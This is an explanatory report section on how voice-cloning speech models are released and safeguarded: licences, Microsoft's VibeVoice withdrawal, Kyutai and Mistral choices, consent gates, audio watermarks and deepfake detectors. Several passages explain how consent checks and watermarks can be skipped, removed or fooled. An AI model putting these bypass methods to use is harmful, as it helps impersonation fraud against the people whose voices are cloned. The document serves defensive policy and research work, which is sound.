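Preset voices do the most to protect the public from impersonation. An engine that contains only Anna's voice cannot copy a stranger's voice from a voicemail, whoever uses it, online or offline, even if the manufacturer is dishonest. The protection also holds if the engine is stolen, provided the stolen software does not include a speaker encoder or another way to add voices. Preset voices do not protect Anna, whose voice every user can use, or stop a scammer who only needs to sound like an ordinary customer-service agent.

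Vetting mainly protects against dishonest or careless companies. Microsoft can turn away an applicant with no plausible product, and ElevenLabs' audio team could refuse to make a custom voice without proof of consent. If an approved company later breaks its contract, the licensor knows its name and address and can usually withhold future business, which is an advantage over open-weight release. But vetting a carmaker does not screen the people who will buy its cars, and the carmaker could not reasonably be asked to vet 500,000 drivers.

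Software locks mostly protect the licensor's income. ReadSpeaker's file can stop a customer from using a voice without a licence or after the licence expires, and an expiry date can help a performer who has agreed to lend her voice for a limited time. The file does not check whether the voice is being used to tell a lie. Locks can also fail, so a licensor should assume that some copies will eventually run outside their intended product.

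Vetting and locks matter much more if a product includes voice cloning. A carmaker that let drivers add a family member's voice would need a consent check that worked inside the car, with nobody at the speech company to review doubtful cases. The licensor could require this check in the contract and test it before the first sale. It could also leave the speaker encoder out of the car and create new voices on a server, checking consent there before sending the finished voice to the car. The driver would need a connection only to add the voice, and could then use it offline.

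## What control is left once a voice model can be downloaded?

Once anyone can download a voice model, the developer's most reliable control is to have left certain parts out of the files. A model published without the part that processes new voices cannot clone them unless someone builds a replacement. The developer can also set licence terms, ask for a name before the download or put a consent check in the code, but these mostly affect people willing to follow the rules.

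### What the common licences forbid

Developers usually publish speech models under a standard licence, and most of these licences are older than modern voice cloning. Programmers use the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences for ordinary software. Creative Commons wrote CC BY and CC BY-NC for works such as photographs and articles. OpenRAIL-M is a newer licence written for AI models.

| Licence | Example | Commercial use? | Limits on what the speech is for? | Duties when passing the model on |
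|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | VibeVoice | Yes | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Mistral AI's earlier Voxtral models | Yes | None | The same, and mark changed files |
| CC BY 4.0 | Pocket TTS | Yes | None | Credit the developer and note any changes |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Voxtral TTS | No | Only the ban on commercial use | The same as for CC BY |
| OpenRAIL-M | Supertonic 3 | Yes | A list of prohibited uses | Put the same restrictions in the new terms |

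Only OpenRAIL-M deals with misuse directly. The version by BigScience, a research collaboration, prohibits impersonating people without their consent and gives deepfakes as an example. It also prohibits spreading false information to harm others.

Anyone who shares the model or a modified version of it is supposed to pass these restrictions on. Suppose a company in Seoul publishes a speech model, a hobbyist in Leeds modifies it, and a business in Ohio builds an app with the modified version. The hobbyist has to include the ban on impersonation in the terms for the new version, and the business has to do the same for anyone who gets the model from its app. If the company in Seoul had released the model under the MIT license, it could not require either of them to pass on such a ban.

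OpenRAIL-M also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely. This right could matter for software that regularly connects to the developer, but the developer cannot restrict a file on a laptop that never connects.

For all five licences, normally only the developer, or whoever else owns the rights in the model, can enforce the terms. If a stranger clones a woman's voice, she usually cannot sue for breach of the licence, even if it forbids what the stranger did, because she did not grant it. She has to rely on other law or persuade the developer to act.

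To enforce the licence, the developer has to find the user and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. Enforcement is most realistic against a company that sells a product, because it has a name, an address and lawyers who read licences. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is also unsettled, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. Without copyright, the developer would have to enforce the licence as a contract, which is harder against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

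### Breaking a licence and breaking the law

A fraudster who uses an MIT-licensed model to imitate a bank customer and empty her account commits a crime but probably does not break the licence, which has no rule about what people do with the speech.

Suppose a café owner uses one of Voxtral's preset voices for the café's telephone greeting. This breaches the non-commercial licence, and Mistral AI could in principle sue. But the owner has not deceived anyone or copied anyone's voice without permission, and the same greeting would be acceptable if it came from Mistral's paid API.

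The non-commercial rule restricts users according to whether they seek money, which is a poor guide to whether they will cause harm. It arguably prohibits use by a fraudster as well as by a café, but it may allow a prankster to fake a politician's voice for fun.

A breach matters more when the licence prohibits the harmful use itself. If the fraudster had used an OpenRAIL-M model, the developer would have had grounds to act against him even if the police did nothing. But the developer, like the police, would still have to find out who made the call.

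A developer can also forbid uses that the law allows. Microsoft's terms for its speech model VibeVoice rule out cloning a real person's voice for satire without that person's recorded consent, although many countries protect at least some satire of this kind.

### Microsoft publishes and withdraws VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's official page, *VibeVoice* (2025). The model was for long recordings such as podcasts, with up to four speakers and 90 minutes of speech. Users could give it a sample of each speaker's voice to copy.

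The model was released under the MIT licence, which permits any use, but its model card, the page that describes a published model, prohibited some uses. *VibeVoice*, a copy of the original card, states that the release was "not intended or licensed for" cloning someone's voice without explicit, recorded consent, and lists satire, advertising and ransom as examples. A user who read only the licence would not have seen these prohibitions.

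The card also described safeguards, including a spoken announcement in every audio file saying that AI had generated it, and a log of requests that Microsoft would search for signs of abuse. Microsoft could log requests to a demonstration on its own servers. But it could log what people did with a copy on their own computers only if the software sent reports, and users could switch off any reporting.

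On 4 September, ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the larger of the two VibeVoice models from Hugging Face and the code from the code-sharing site GitHub. The date comes from *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for an outsider's backup on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The outsider had saved the models and a copy of the code from about two days earlier.

Microsoft restored the GitHub page the next day without the code. It said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe the cases or say how many there were. The installation section of its documentation, mirrored in *VibeVoice-TTS*, is more strongly worded and contains only the sentence "Disabled due to widespread misuse."

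It is unclear how Microsoft learned of the misuse. It may have seen publicly posted clips or received complaints, neither of which requires access to users' computers. The developer of a downloadable model can therefore learn of misuse, but probably only after someone has heard the result.

Microsoft first said that the page would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It was still using this wording in December, but later replaced it with a plain statement that it had removed the code. Microsoft could not have met the original condition, because other people already had copies that it could not change.

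### What remained available

In the summer of 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, people could still get every part of the original release, though not all of it from Microsoft.

| Part of VibeVoice | From Microsoft | From others |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the original speech models | Removed in September 2025 | Backups, including the one on PyPI |
| Weights of the smaller model (1.5B) | Still on Hugging Face | Not needed |
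| Weights of the larger model (7B, or Large) | Removed in September 2025 | Copies on Hugging Face |
| Real-time model with supplied voices | Available since December 2025 | Copies on Hugging Face |

The second row is the most surprising, because in August 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* still listed 5.41 gigabytes of files for the smaller model, and the weights were those Microsoft had uploaded a year earlier. The project's official page linked to the weights and marked only the online demonstration as disabled. Microsoft had stopped supplying the program for running the model, but that was the part others could most easily copy.

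By July 2026, the larger model was no longer in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection. In August, a Hugging Face account called VibeVoice, whose owner is not identified, offered it in a form that works with one of the most popular AI software libraries. Outsiders had therefore kept the model's voice cloning available after Microsoft withdrew it.

Microsoft had little basis for objecting to these copies, because the MIT licence allows anyone to copy and republish the model and has no clause that lets the developer revoke this permission. Hugging Face could have removed the copies under its own rules, but it would have had to look for more than one. The *VibeVoice* copy with the original model card was made from another user's copy. It had only three downloads in a month, but it could replace a more popular copy if that one disappeared.

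The withdrawal may still have reduced casual use. Someone who heard about VibeVoice in 2026 and went to the official page would have found no instructions for installing the original model. But a determined person could find a backup with a web search, so the withdrawal probably would not have stopped someone with a particular victim in mind.

### A second VibeVoice without cloning

Microsoft took a different approach with its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on 3 December 2025. The model begins speaking in about 0.3 seconds and can continue for about ten minutes. Microsoft left out the acoustic tokenizer, the part that turns a recording into numbers the model can imitate. According to *VibeVoice*, a copy of the new model's card, this was to stop users from creating their own voices.

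Microsoft supplied ready-made voices, and two weeks later it added experimental ones in nine more languages and 11 styles of English. Microsoft said users who wanted a different voice had to ask the team. The company could therefore ask them whose voice it was, as ElevenLabs' audio team can with its on-device customers.

The new model's card, also reproduced in *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, forbids people to disable the model's safeguards or reverse-engineer it as well. Someone who intends to commit fraud will ignore this rule, as they would have ignored the first model's rules. But they lack the tokenizer just as an honest user does, and any copy of the model they find elsewhere lacks it too.

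Many people seem to want speech synthesis even without cloning. In July 2026, Microsoft listed about 649,000 downloads for VibeVoice-Realtime, which leaves out cloning, and 35,100 for the older 1.5B model. The gap does not prove that users preferred preset voices, since the new model was also smaller, faster and supplied with working code. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

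### Kyutai withholds cloning and then publishes it

Kyutai left voice cloning out of its first public text-to-speech model in July 2025, five months before Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime. Kyutai said in its announcement that this was "to prevent abuse", and on the project's page that it wanted people's voices to be cloned only with their consent. It preferred this restriction to a watermark, which it considered too easy to remove from an open model.

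Users could choose from hundreds of voices that Kyutai had prepared from public speech collections. They could also donate their own voice anonymously, but then everyone else could use it. Neither option helped someone with motor neurone disease who wanted a private copy of their own voice.

A few months later, Kyutai published a smaller model that could clone voices, trained on public data so that researchers could compare methods fairly. It scored 74.9% for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 80.9% for the main model. Kyutai reasoned that this score was similar to those of some existing models, such as Sesame's CSM, and that the smaller model therefore "seems safe to open source".

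This argument from marginal risk might equally have justified releasing the main model in full. In the comparison Kyutai published with the main model, it scored 77.1 for similarity in English and CSM scored 82.5. The main model was better in other ways, getting 2.8% of words wrong compared with 5.5% for CSM. Kyutai may have thought a close likeness was more dangerous when the speech was also clear, though it did not say so.

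In January 2026, Kyutai released Pocket TTS with voice cloning. Harvey reported that the model needed only five seconds of audio to clone a voice. Kyutai did not explain in the documentation why it was now willing to publish cloning. Perhaps it again judged that similar tools already existed, which would have been easier to argue by then.

Kyutai did not offer the same cloning on its own website. In September 2026, its *Text-to-speech* page had a demonstration with supplied voices, and Kyutai told visitors there that they could clone a voice from any sample if they ran the model locally. This keeps Kyutai from generating fakes itself, but does less to protect people whose voices others want to fake.

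### What a download gate records

Kyutai published Pocket TTS in two versions and restricted access only to the one that can clone voices. The terms of access prohibit cloning a voice without consent, making fraudulent calls, and passing off generated speech as a genuine recording. Kyutai disclaims liability for any use that breaks these terms.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how a developer can require users to request access before downloading a model. By default, the site approves every request automatically and gives the developer the user's username and email address. The developer can choose to approve requests by hand instead. They can also add questions, for example about the user's country, employer or intended use, and download a list of everyone who requested access.

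Manual approval would make a gate more like Microsoft's review for its embedded voices, but it takes a lot of work for a popular model. In April 2026, Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection listed 32,600 downloads for the gated version of Pocket TTS and 35,800 for the version without cloning. Even if only a tenth of the gated downloads came from new users, Kyutai would have had to read more than 3,000 requests, and it would have had no easy way to check the answers.

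An automatic gate still makes the rules hard to miss and lets the developer warn users about a problem. If the police already had a suspect, Kyutai's list might show that the suspect had accepted the ban on impersonation. But the list would not help them trace a recording to a suspect, because everyone on it downloaded the same model. A fraudster could also have signed up with a throwaway email address.

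### Copies without the gate

Because CC BY lets anyone share Pocket TTS, OpenEnsemble could publish its ungated copy without asking Kyutai. It had a practical reason to do so, because Hugging Face requires each user of a gated model to log in or give their software a personal access code, which is a nuisance for a program that is supposed to install itself. Another user published a second copy, *pocket-tts-ungated*, which had six downloads in a month.

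OpenEnsemble tells its users that they must still follow Kyutai's rules on consent and impersonation. *PocketTTS ONNX*, an outsider's conversion of the model to another file format, repeats the rules too. It is much less clear whether the rules bind someone who gets the model this way. CC BY doesn't ban impersonation, and it gives every recipient a licence directly from the original developer. It also forbids anyone who passes the work on from adding terms that restrict what the licence allows. A person who downloads OpenEnsemble's copy has not clicked "agree" on Kyutai's page, so Kyutai would find it harder to argue that they had accepted anything beyond CC BY.

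Kyutai could have chosen a licence that banned redistribution and then asked Hugging Face to take down ungated copies. OpenRAIL-M would have been a compromise, because it allows redistribution but requires copies to carry the same use restrictions. Neither licence would have stopped people from sharing the files privately.

A ban on redistribution would also have prevented much of the outside work on the model. Besides the adaptations for browsers and the Raspberry Pi, Kyutai lists a screen reader and an accessibility tool for games. Some of these projects depend on others. For example, *phoonnx pocket tts* combines an outsider's conversion of the model with voices from Kyutai's version without voice cloning. If Kyutai had required separate permission for each step, some of these developers would probably not have bothered.

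Kyutai's terms require explicit consent for voice cloning, but its list of projects also raises doubts about how closely users follow that rule. One project modifies the computer game *Hogwarts Legacy* to let players talk to any named character "with their original voice". The entry does not mention whether the actors who voiced those characters agreed.

### Mistral AI keeps the encoder

When Mistral AI published Voxtral TTS on 26 March 2026, it withheld the encoder and offered cloning only through its hosted service. Copying has weakened this restriction less than it weakened Kyutai's gate. By the time the model had about 87,000 downloads a month, Mistral AI's Hugging Face page linked to 12 compressed versions and four retrained ones by other people. CC BY-NC allows such versions for non-commercial purposes, but their makers could not have copied the encoder from the public files because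 it was never included.

Mistral AI may have left out the part needed for custom voices for safety or commercial reasons. Microsoft and Kyutai both withheld the equivalent part to prevent misuse. But businesses will also pay for custom voices, and Mistral directs users who want them to its own platform. The same release introduced a licence that sends commercial users to the paid API. Slator reports that developers on forums such as Reddit complained mainly about the lack of custom voices, but also about the new licence.

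On the model's page, Mistral AI says the licence is non-commercial because of the terms of the collections that the preset voices come from. It gives no reason there for leaving out the encoder. In a short note on responsible use, it only tells users to obey the law and avoid misuse.

The explanation for Mistral AI's non-commercial licence is not entirely convincing either. Kyutai also supplies voices from several collections, but it lists a separate licence for each voice and keeps the model under CC BY. Mistral AI could perhaps have limited the non-commercial terms to the voice files too, unless it had also used those recordings to train the model.

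The commercial explanation for the missing encoder seems at least as likely as the safety one, and both could be true. The motive makes no difference to a potential victim today, since the public files cannot copy her voice, but it could affect whether the encoder is released later. A company that withheld it to protect sales might publish it once competitors had made custom voices cheap, while one worried about impersonation would have to consider whether the danger had passed.

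### Consent checks in software that anyone can edit

A developer that does publish cloning can include a consent check with it. Hugging Face proposed a design for this in October 2025 and called it a "voice consent gate". Unlike a download gate, it asks for permission from the person whose voice the model will copy, each time someone creates a clone. *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes how the demonstration works:

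1. A language model writes two short sentences. In the first, the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model. The second is about an everyday topic, such as the weather or coffee, and adds a wider range of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads both sentences into a microphone.
3. A speech recogniser checks that the words match.
4. If they do, the cloning model uses this same recording as its voice sample.

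A hosted service that accepts a separate voice sample has to check that the person giving consent is also the person in the sample. Hugging Face's demonstration avoids this check by using the consent recording as the voice sample, so a fraudster who reads the consent sentences himself gets a clone of his own voice.

Some honest users, however, need a voice sample separate from the consent recording. The film director Ian Barry needed one from before his illness. Hugging Face suggests that developers could change the code to accept other recordings if the speaker consents to their use. A fraudster could then read the consent sentence and submit a recording of somebody else, unless the developer also checked that the two voices matched. Hugging Face mentions such a check only as a possible improvement.

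Hugging Face acknowledges that the consent gate is "not foolproof", because someone could generate the consent sentence with another speech model. People who run the software themselves have a simpler option. They can remove the check, because it is a separate step before the cloning model, which works the same way without it. Hugging Face encourages developers to copy and rearrange the code, and it could hardly allow other changes while preventing this one.

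The same check is much stronger on a server. A visitor to Hugging Face's online demonstration can't edit the program, so they have to read the sentences or find a way to fool the recogniser. Someone who downloads the code and runs it themselves can skip the check.

A voluntary check can still help people who want to behave well. A hospital that helps patients bank their voices could use it to make sure staff always ask for consent, and could save the recordings as evidence. The developer of a free app could include it so that most users, who will never look at the code, have to get the speaker's agreement.

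The consent sentence can also protect people who are asked for a recording under a pretext. One reader of the proposal wrote that near-strangers in the open-source community had asked him for seemingly random recordings of his voice. Another replied that such a request would be harder to disguise if the person had to read a sentence agreeing to be cloned. This helps only if the fraudster uses software that checks for the consent sentence, since a model without that check will accept a recording of any sentence.

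## Can watermarks and detectors replace monitoring when speech is made offline?

A watermark can replace one part of monitoring by letting someone trace a clip to the engine that made it, even if the device never goes online. But somebody has to check the clip, and people who run open-weight models can often leave the watermark out. Detectors that look for traces of synthesis work without the developer's help, but they do much worse on unfamiliar models. Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than a bank could investigate.

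### How AudioSeal marks a clip

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez et al., 2024) introduces AudioSeal, which uses one neural network to generate a watermark and another to detect it.

1. The generator takes a finished piece of speech and produces a second, very quiet sound wave of the same length.
2. The program adds the two waves together to make the marked clip.
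3. When someone checks a clip, the detector gives each of its 16,000 measurements per second a probability that the mark is present.
4. The program averages these probabilities and reports a watermark if the average is above a threshold, normally 0.5.

San Roman and colleagues trained the watermark generator and the detector together. The generator learned to hide the mark under the speech, since people cannot hear a faint sound when a louder one is playing at the same frequencies. Listeners rated the quality of marked clips at 77 out of 100 and the originals at 80. During training, the marked audio was also damaged with noise, echo, filters and speed changes before it reached the detector, so that the detector learned to recognise the mark in altered recordings.

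The program also erased the mark from random stretches of audio, which taught the detector to find where the mark begins and ends. This helps if someone inserts one synthetic word, such as "yes", into a genuine recording. An older watermark, WavMark, can locate a mark only to the nearest second.

### What the mark can identify

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. A developer could assign a number to each version of its model or to each customer, but numbering each of the 500,000 cars that speak in Anna's voice would take 19 bits.

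Reading the number in a mark is harder than detecting the mark. With 10,000 possible numbers, and after a range of edits to the audio, AudioSeal detected the mark and chose the right number for only 56% of five-second clips. When it detected a mark, it chose the wrong number 12% of the time. Such an error is a nuisance if the number identifies a model version, but could lead to a false accusation if it identifies a customer.

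Newer watermarks can carry much more data. *VocBulwark* (2026) describes one that is added inside the speech generator and carries up to 2,000 bits per second. More than 98% of the bits were still correct after MP3 or Opus compression. At that rate, an engine could repeat a 19-bit car number about 100 times a second, and the repeats would correct most errors.

Giving each device its own number also reduces privacy. Every recording of a person speaking through a communication aid would contain a number that identifies their device. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to find dissidents, and companies could use them to find whistleblowers. A licensor could reduce this risk by giving each manufacturer one number instead, but it could then trace a clip only to the manufacturer.

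### Adding a mark or training it in

AudioSeal adds a watermark to speech after it has been generated. This works well on a hosted service, because the customer receives only the marked version. On a user's own computer, anyone who can edit the program can skip the watermarking step. Kyutai, where one of AudioSeal's developers worked, gave a similar reason for withholding voice cloning from its first public model instead of relying on a watermark.

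In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained MusicGen, a music generator, on 20,000 hours of watermarked music. The model learned to reproduce the watermark, so its output was marked without any extra step. The detector recognised 98.6% of clips from the smaller version of the model and wrongly flagged about 2 in 10,000 other clips.

The mark also survived changes to the program around the model. San Roman and colleagues replaced the decoder, the part that turns tokens into sound, with two alternatives, and the detector still recognised 98% of clips with one and 95% with the other. After light retraining on unmarked music, it recognised about three-quarters of clips. Heavy retraining removed almost every mark, but the model then differed from the original about as much as one trained from scratch, so starting with the marked model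 had little benefit.

This method requires the developer to train the model from scratch, and the mark is weaker than one added afterwards. After compression with AAC, a common format for music and video, the detector found 81% of the trained-in marks and 97% of the added ones. These results come from music and might be worse for cloned speech, because a voice-cloning model imitates the sample it receives, which normally has no mark.

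*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) presents a method that marks speech during generation and leaves the released model unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it. But if the weights contain no mark, a person can presumably run them with a different program and get unmarked speech.

| Release | Most suitable mark | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | Added after generation, with a customer number | The provider controls every step | Someone may remove it from the finished clip |
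| Licensed engine | Added inside the closed engine, with a customer or device number | The manufacturer receives no code that it can easily edit | The same, and the number may expose a user |
| Open weights | Trained into the weights | Users can edit everything around the model | Retraining can weaken it, and every copy has the same mark |

Watermarks are probably most useful for licensed engines. If a thief copied Anna's voice and the engine out of a car and used them for scam calls, the watermark in the audio would still identify the carmaker, or even that car. The licensor would learn where the leak started without having received any sentences from drivers.

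### Who can read the marks in use

Google's SynthID is now the most widely shared audio watermark among large companies. It marks speech from Google's Gemini and audio from ElevenLabs, which adopted it in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*).

A watermark is useful only to people who have a detector for it. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID website to the public after more than a year of limited testing. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reported that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Neither that article nor Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names ElevenLabs as a partner, though Google DeepMind's list may be incomplete. Someone with a suspicious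 voicemail therefore cannot assume that the site would recognise audio from ElevenLabs.

The checker in Google's Gemini app recognises only Google's marks. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, each user gets about ten audio checks a day, which is enough for someone checking one voicemail but not for a phone company screening calls. On the same help page, Google tells users that a missing mark means its AI did not make the image or video. This is too strong, because Google also acknowledges there that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

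Resemble AI published the detector for PerTh, the watermark in audio from its downloadable Chatterbox models. Anyone can run a short script on their own computer and get a 1 for marked audio or a 0 for unmarked. The mark does not identify the model version or the customer (Jin, 2026, *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*). Resemble AI stopped selling speech synthesis in August 2026, but people can still check clips made with Chatterbox because the detector is public.

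An open detector also helps people who want to defeat the watermark. San Roman and colleagues found that attackers with a copy of AudioSeal's detector could hide most watermarks and keep the speech clear, while attackers without it had to damage the sound much more. They therefore recommend keeping the detector's weights private. A website like Google's is a reasonable compromise because people can submit clips without getting the detector itself, but Google decides who may check clips and how often.

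Most attackers would not need such methods with Chatterbox, because it adds the PerTh watermark in the last stage of generation and users can edit the program to skip that step. The watermark therefore works mainly for people who keep the default setting. PerTh's public tools can also add the watermark to a genuine recording, making it look synthetic, so a detector result of 1 does not prove that Chatterbox made the clip.

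According to Jin, companies that ran the faster version of the model packaged by NVIDIA did not get watermarking by default and had to ask Resemble AI for a separate key. A large company's voice agent could therefore produce speech with no watermark, even when a hobbyist's download of the model marked every clip.

### Ordinary compression and telephone lines

Watermarks generally survive compression into common audio formats. San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips and could tell them apart almost perfectly after MP3 or AAC compression. White noise lowered the detection rate to 86%. AudioSeal and WavMark each failed after a filter removed the frequencies that its watermark relied on.

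Phone calls are a particular concern because they discard high frequencies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that AudioSeal puts most of its mark below about 2,000 hertz, a range that survives the reduction to telephone quality. At least 99.7% of AudioSeal's bits were correct when averaged over six ways of compressing audio. PerTh puts even more of its signal in the low frequencies, but this changes the original sound more.

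Older watermarks did much worse on calls. Pindrop's *Does Watermarking Protect Against Deepfake Attacks?* reports equal error rates of 15 to 30% for two traditional methods after phone processing, meaning that when the detector was set to miss marks as often as it raised false alarms, each error occurred at that rate. Pindrop sells detectors that compete with watermarks, but its result is consistent with the failure of ElevenLabs' own detector on a phone recording of the Biden robocall.

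*CallShield* (2026) treats a call as an unreliable data line. Each piece of audio carries one bit, and the system corrects errors and resends damaged messages. This can work during a call between two phones that both run the software. It cannot repair a recording that someone uploads the next day, because the system can no longer resend the message.

Neural codecs, which compress sound with neural networks, are a bigger problem for watermarks than MP3. They reduce speech to tokens, much as Voxtral's encoder does, and then rebuild the sound. Preserving a signal that people cannot hear does little to improve the result, so a codec may discard the watermark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares AudioSeal and WavMark with a new method, DeltaMark. The table shows the share of watermarks that each detector found.

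| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| AAC at 64 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A neural codec at three quality settings | 55%, 77% and 91% | 0% | 97%, 99% and 99.5% |
| Another neural codec | 0% | 0% | 7% |

DeltaMark was not trained on either neural codec, so its success with one of them is encouraging. But its failure with the other shows that a good result on one codec is weak evidence of how a watermark will perform on the next. *CochlearMark* (2026) found that detection was similarly sensitive to the amount of compression. Its detector recognised 87% of marks at a neural codec's higher data rate and 20% at a quarter of that rate.

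Training watermarks on newer codecs may help. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), two recent codecs gave the best general protection when used in training, but a watermark trained on either one did not survive the other. If calling apps adopt neural codecs to save data, ordinary calls could accidentally erase many existing watermarks.

### Deliberate removal

People who want to remove a watermark usually can. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, using more than 200,000 marked clips. The simulated attackers did not know how the watermarks worked and had no access to the detectors. None of the watermarks withstood every distortion. In *CochlearMark*, a removal program defeated all five watermarks it was tested on.

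A developer can improve the watermark in its next release, but not in clips that people already have. An open-weight developer also cannot make users install the new version.

Watermarks can still catch people who don't think to remove them. Paul Carpenter, who made the fake Biden recording, used an account that ElevenLabs reportedly traced within days, and he may never have considered a watermark. A careful fraudster could avoid having to remove one by choosing a model that doesn't add it.

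### Detectors that look for traces of synthesis

Other detectors look for patterns that synthesis leaves in the sound, such as small irregularities in how its frequencies line up. Developers train them on large collections of real and synthetic speech. The detector gives each clip a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be for the clip to count as synthetic. This method requires nothing from the company that made the voice, so it can work on speech from a private copy of an open-weight model.

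These detectors do very well on speech from models represented in their training data. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.83% for one leading design when the training and test speech came from the same models. Performance dropped when the test added speech from eight newer systems, because the detector had learned narrow clues that were missing from the newer systems' speech.

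Fakes that people have actually circulated are even harder to detect. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) discusses Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of such fakes from social media and elsewhere. Leading audio detectors scored about 50% lower on it than on earlier test sets, by a standard measure of how well a detector separates real clips from fakes. Most older test sets contain calm, scripted speech, so they are a poor test of whether a detector would catch a scammer imitating a frightened grandchild on a bad phone line.

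*ICLAD* (2026) offers one possible improvement. Its system gives a general audio model a specialised detector's result and examples to compare with the suspicious clip, so it does not need retraining for each new kind of fake. It did better than specialised detectors on realistic fakes, but this does not show how well it would work on a live call.

Detectors can also mistake processed real speech for synthetic speech. San Roman and colleagues tested a classifier that perfectly separated untouched recordings from speech made by Meta's Voicebox model. They then passed the real recordings through a vocoder, a program that rebuilds a sound wave from a description of its frequencies. In the hardest comparison, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, and it flagged 19% of the real recordings as synthetic. A call that passes through a neural codec might cause similar mistakes.

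Watermarks can make detectors less accurate if they appear in the training data. When most synthetic examples carry a mark and the real ones don't, a detector may learn to look for the mark. Resemble AI's *The Watermark Shortcut* reports that one academic detector's equal error rate rose from 16.4% to 74.6% in the most severe test. In another test, a commercial detector's false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 13%. Resemble AI now sells detectors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the problem is easy to understand and other developers can check for it.

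Publishing a model's weights can help people who build detectors, because they can generate as many training examples as they like. They can do this with Pocket TTS, for instance, without asking Kyutai, but not with a version that a fraudster has retrained and kept private.

### One million calls

Suppose a bank receives one million calls, and 100 of them use synthetic speech. The bank has a detector that catches 95% of synthetic speech and wrongly flags 1% of real speech. It can also check for a watermark, which 40 of the 100 synthetic calls contain. Assume the watermark check finds every mark and wrongly flags one call in a million.

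| | Trace detector | Watermark check |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic calls found | 95 | 40 |
| Synthetic calls missed | 5 | 60 |
| Real calls wrongly flagged | 9,999 | About 1 |
| Chance that a flagged call is synthetic | About 0.9% | About 98% |

The detector wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 real calls, so only about one flag in 106 is correct. If employees spent three minutes on each flagged call, they would need about 505 hours to find 95 synthetic calls. If the bank blocked flagged calls automatically, it would cut off 9,999 customers speaking in their own voices.

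The bank could trust a watermark alarm much more, but the check would miss 60 synthetic calls, and these are unlikely to be a random selection. A fraudster has more reason than an honest customer to use a model that doesn't add a watermark, so the check could find 40% of all synthetic speech and almost none of the fraud. The bank can infer very little from a missing watermark about whether a caller is real.

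Synthetic speech is not necessarily fraudulent either. Some of the 100 callers may have motor neurone disease and use a synthetic voice made from recordings of their own speech. The bank would be wrong to hang up on them just because both tools correctly flagged their speech as synthetic.

Checking fewer calls makes the detector more useful. Suppose 10,000 callers ask to send money to a new account, and 60 of them use synthetic speech. The detector would find 57 of these and wrongly flag about 99 real callers. More than a third of its flags would now be correct, and the bank could reasonably call all 156 customers back on the numbers it has on file.

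One false alarm per million is an optimistic assumption for a watermark. A detector that looks for a fixed 20-bit pattern would find it by chance in about one in a million unmarked clips if unmarked speech produced random bits, but it may not. Testing the rate also takes many clips, because 10,000 unmarked clips without a false alarm would show only that the rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. DeltaMark wrongly flagged 1% of clips after AAC compression. At that rate, the bank would get as many false alarms from the watermark as from the trace detector.

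### Marking the real caller

A different approach is to mark genuine speech and treat an unmarked call with suspicion. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this on ordinary iPhones and Android phones. The caller's phone emits sound too high for people to hear and records how it reflects from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. The software combines these movements with the speech to make a watermark, and the other person's phone checks it. A cloned voice played into the phone would lack the matching face movements.

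Hao and colleagues tested the system with 22 speakers, eight phones and four real-world settings, and it added less than 0.2 seconds of delay. The system does not depend on which model a fraudster uses or whether its developer added a watermark. But both people need the app, so a missing mark would mean little until most callers had the app. It would also flag people who use communication aids as suspicious, since their faces do not produce the speech.

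### What request logs add

A watermark is embedded in the audio, so anyone with the right detector can check an anonymously uploaded fake without knowing which company to ask for request logs. This works even if the provider has deleted its logs or never kept any, as with OpenAI's zero data retention option. It also works for speech from a licensed engine that has been offline since it left the factory.

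A victim who has no recording cannot check for a watermark, but a hosted provider can still search its logs for the words she remembers.

A hosted provider can also spot a suspicious pattern of requests in its logs before a victim complains. An offline engine could correctly watermark hundreds of scam clips without anyone noticing the pattern. Even if police later collected several of the clips, a watermark that identified only the model would not show whether the same person had made them.

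A licensor can recover some ability to trace misuse by putting a customer or device number in the watermark and keeping a private list of who received each number. It could then trace a misused clip without collecting what every user says. An open-weight developer cannot do this because every copy of the model carries the same mark. Tracing the person would still depend on other evidence, such as phone records or payments.

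## Who is answerable in law, and what can the owner of a voice enforce?

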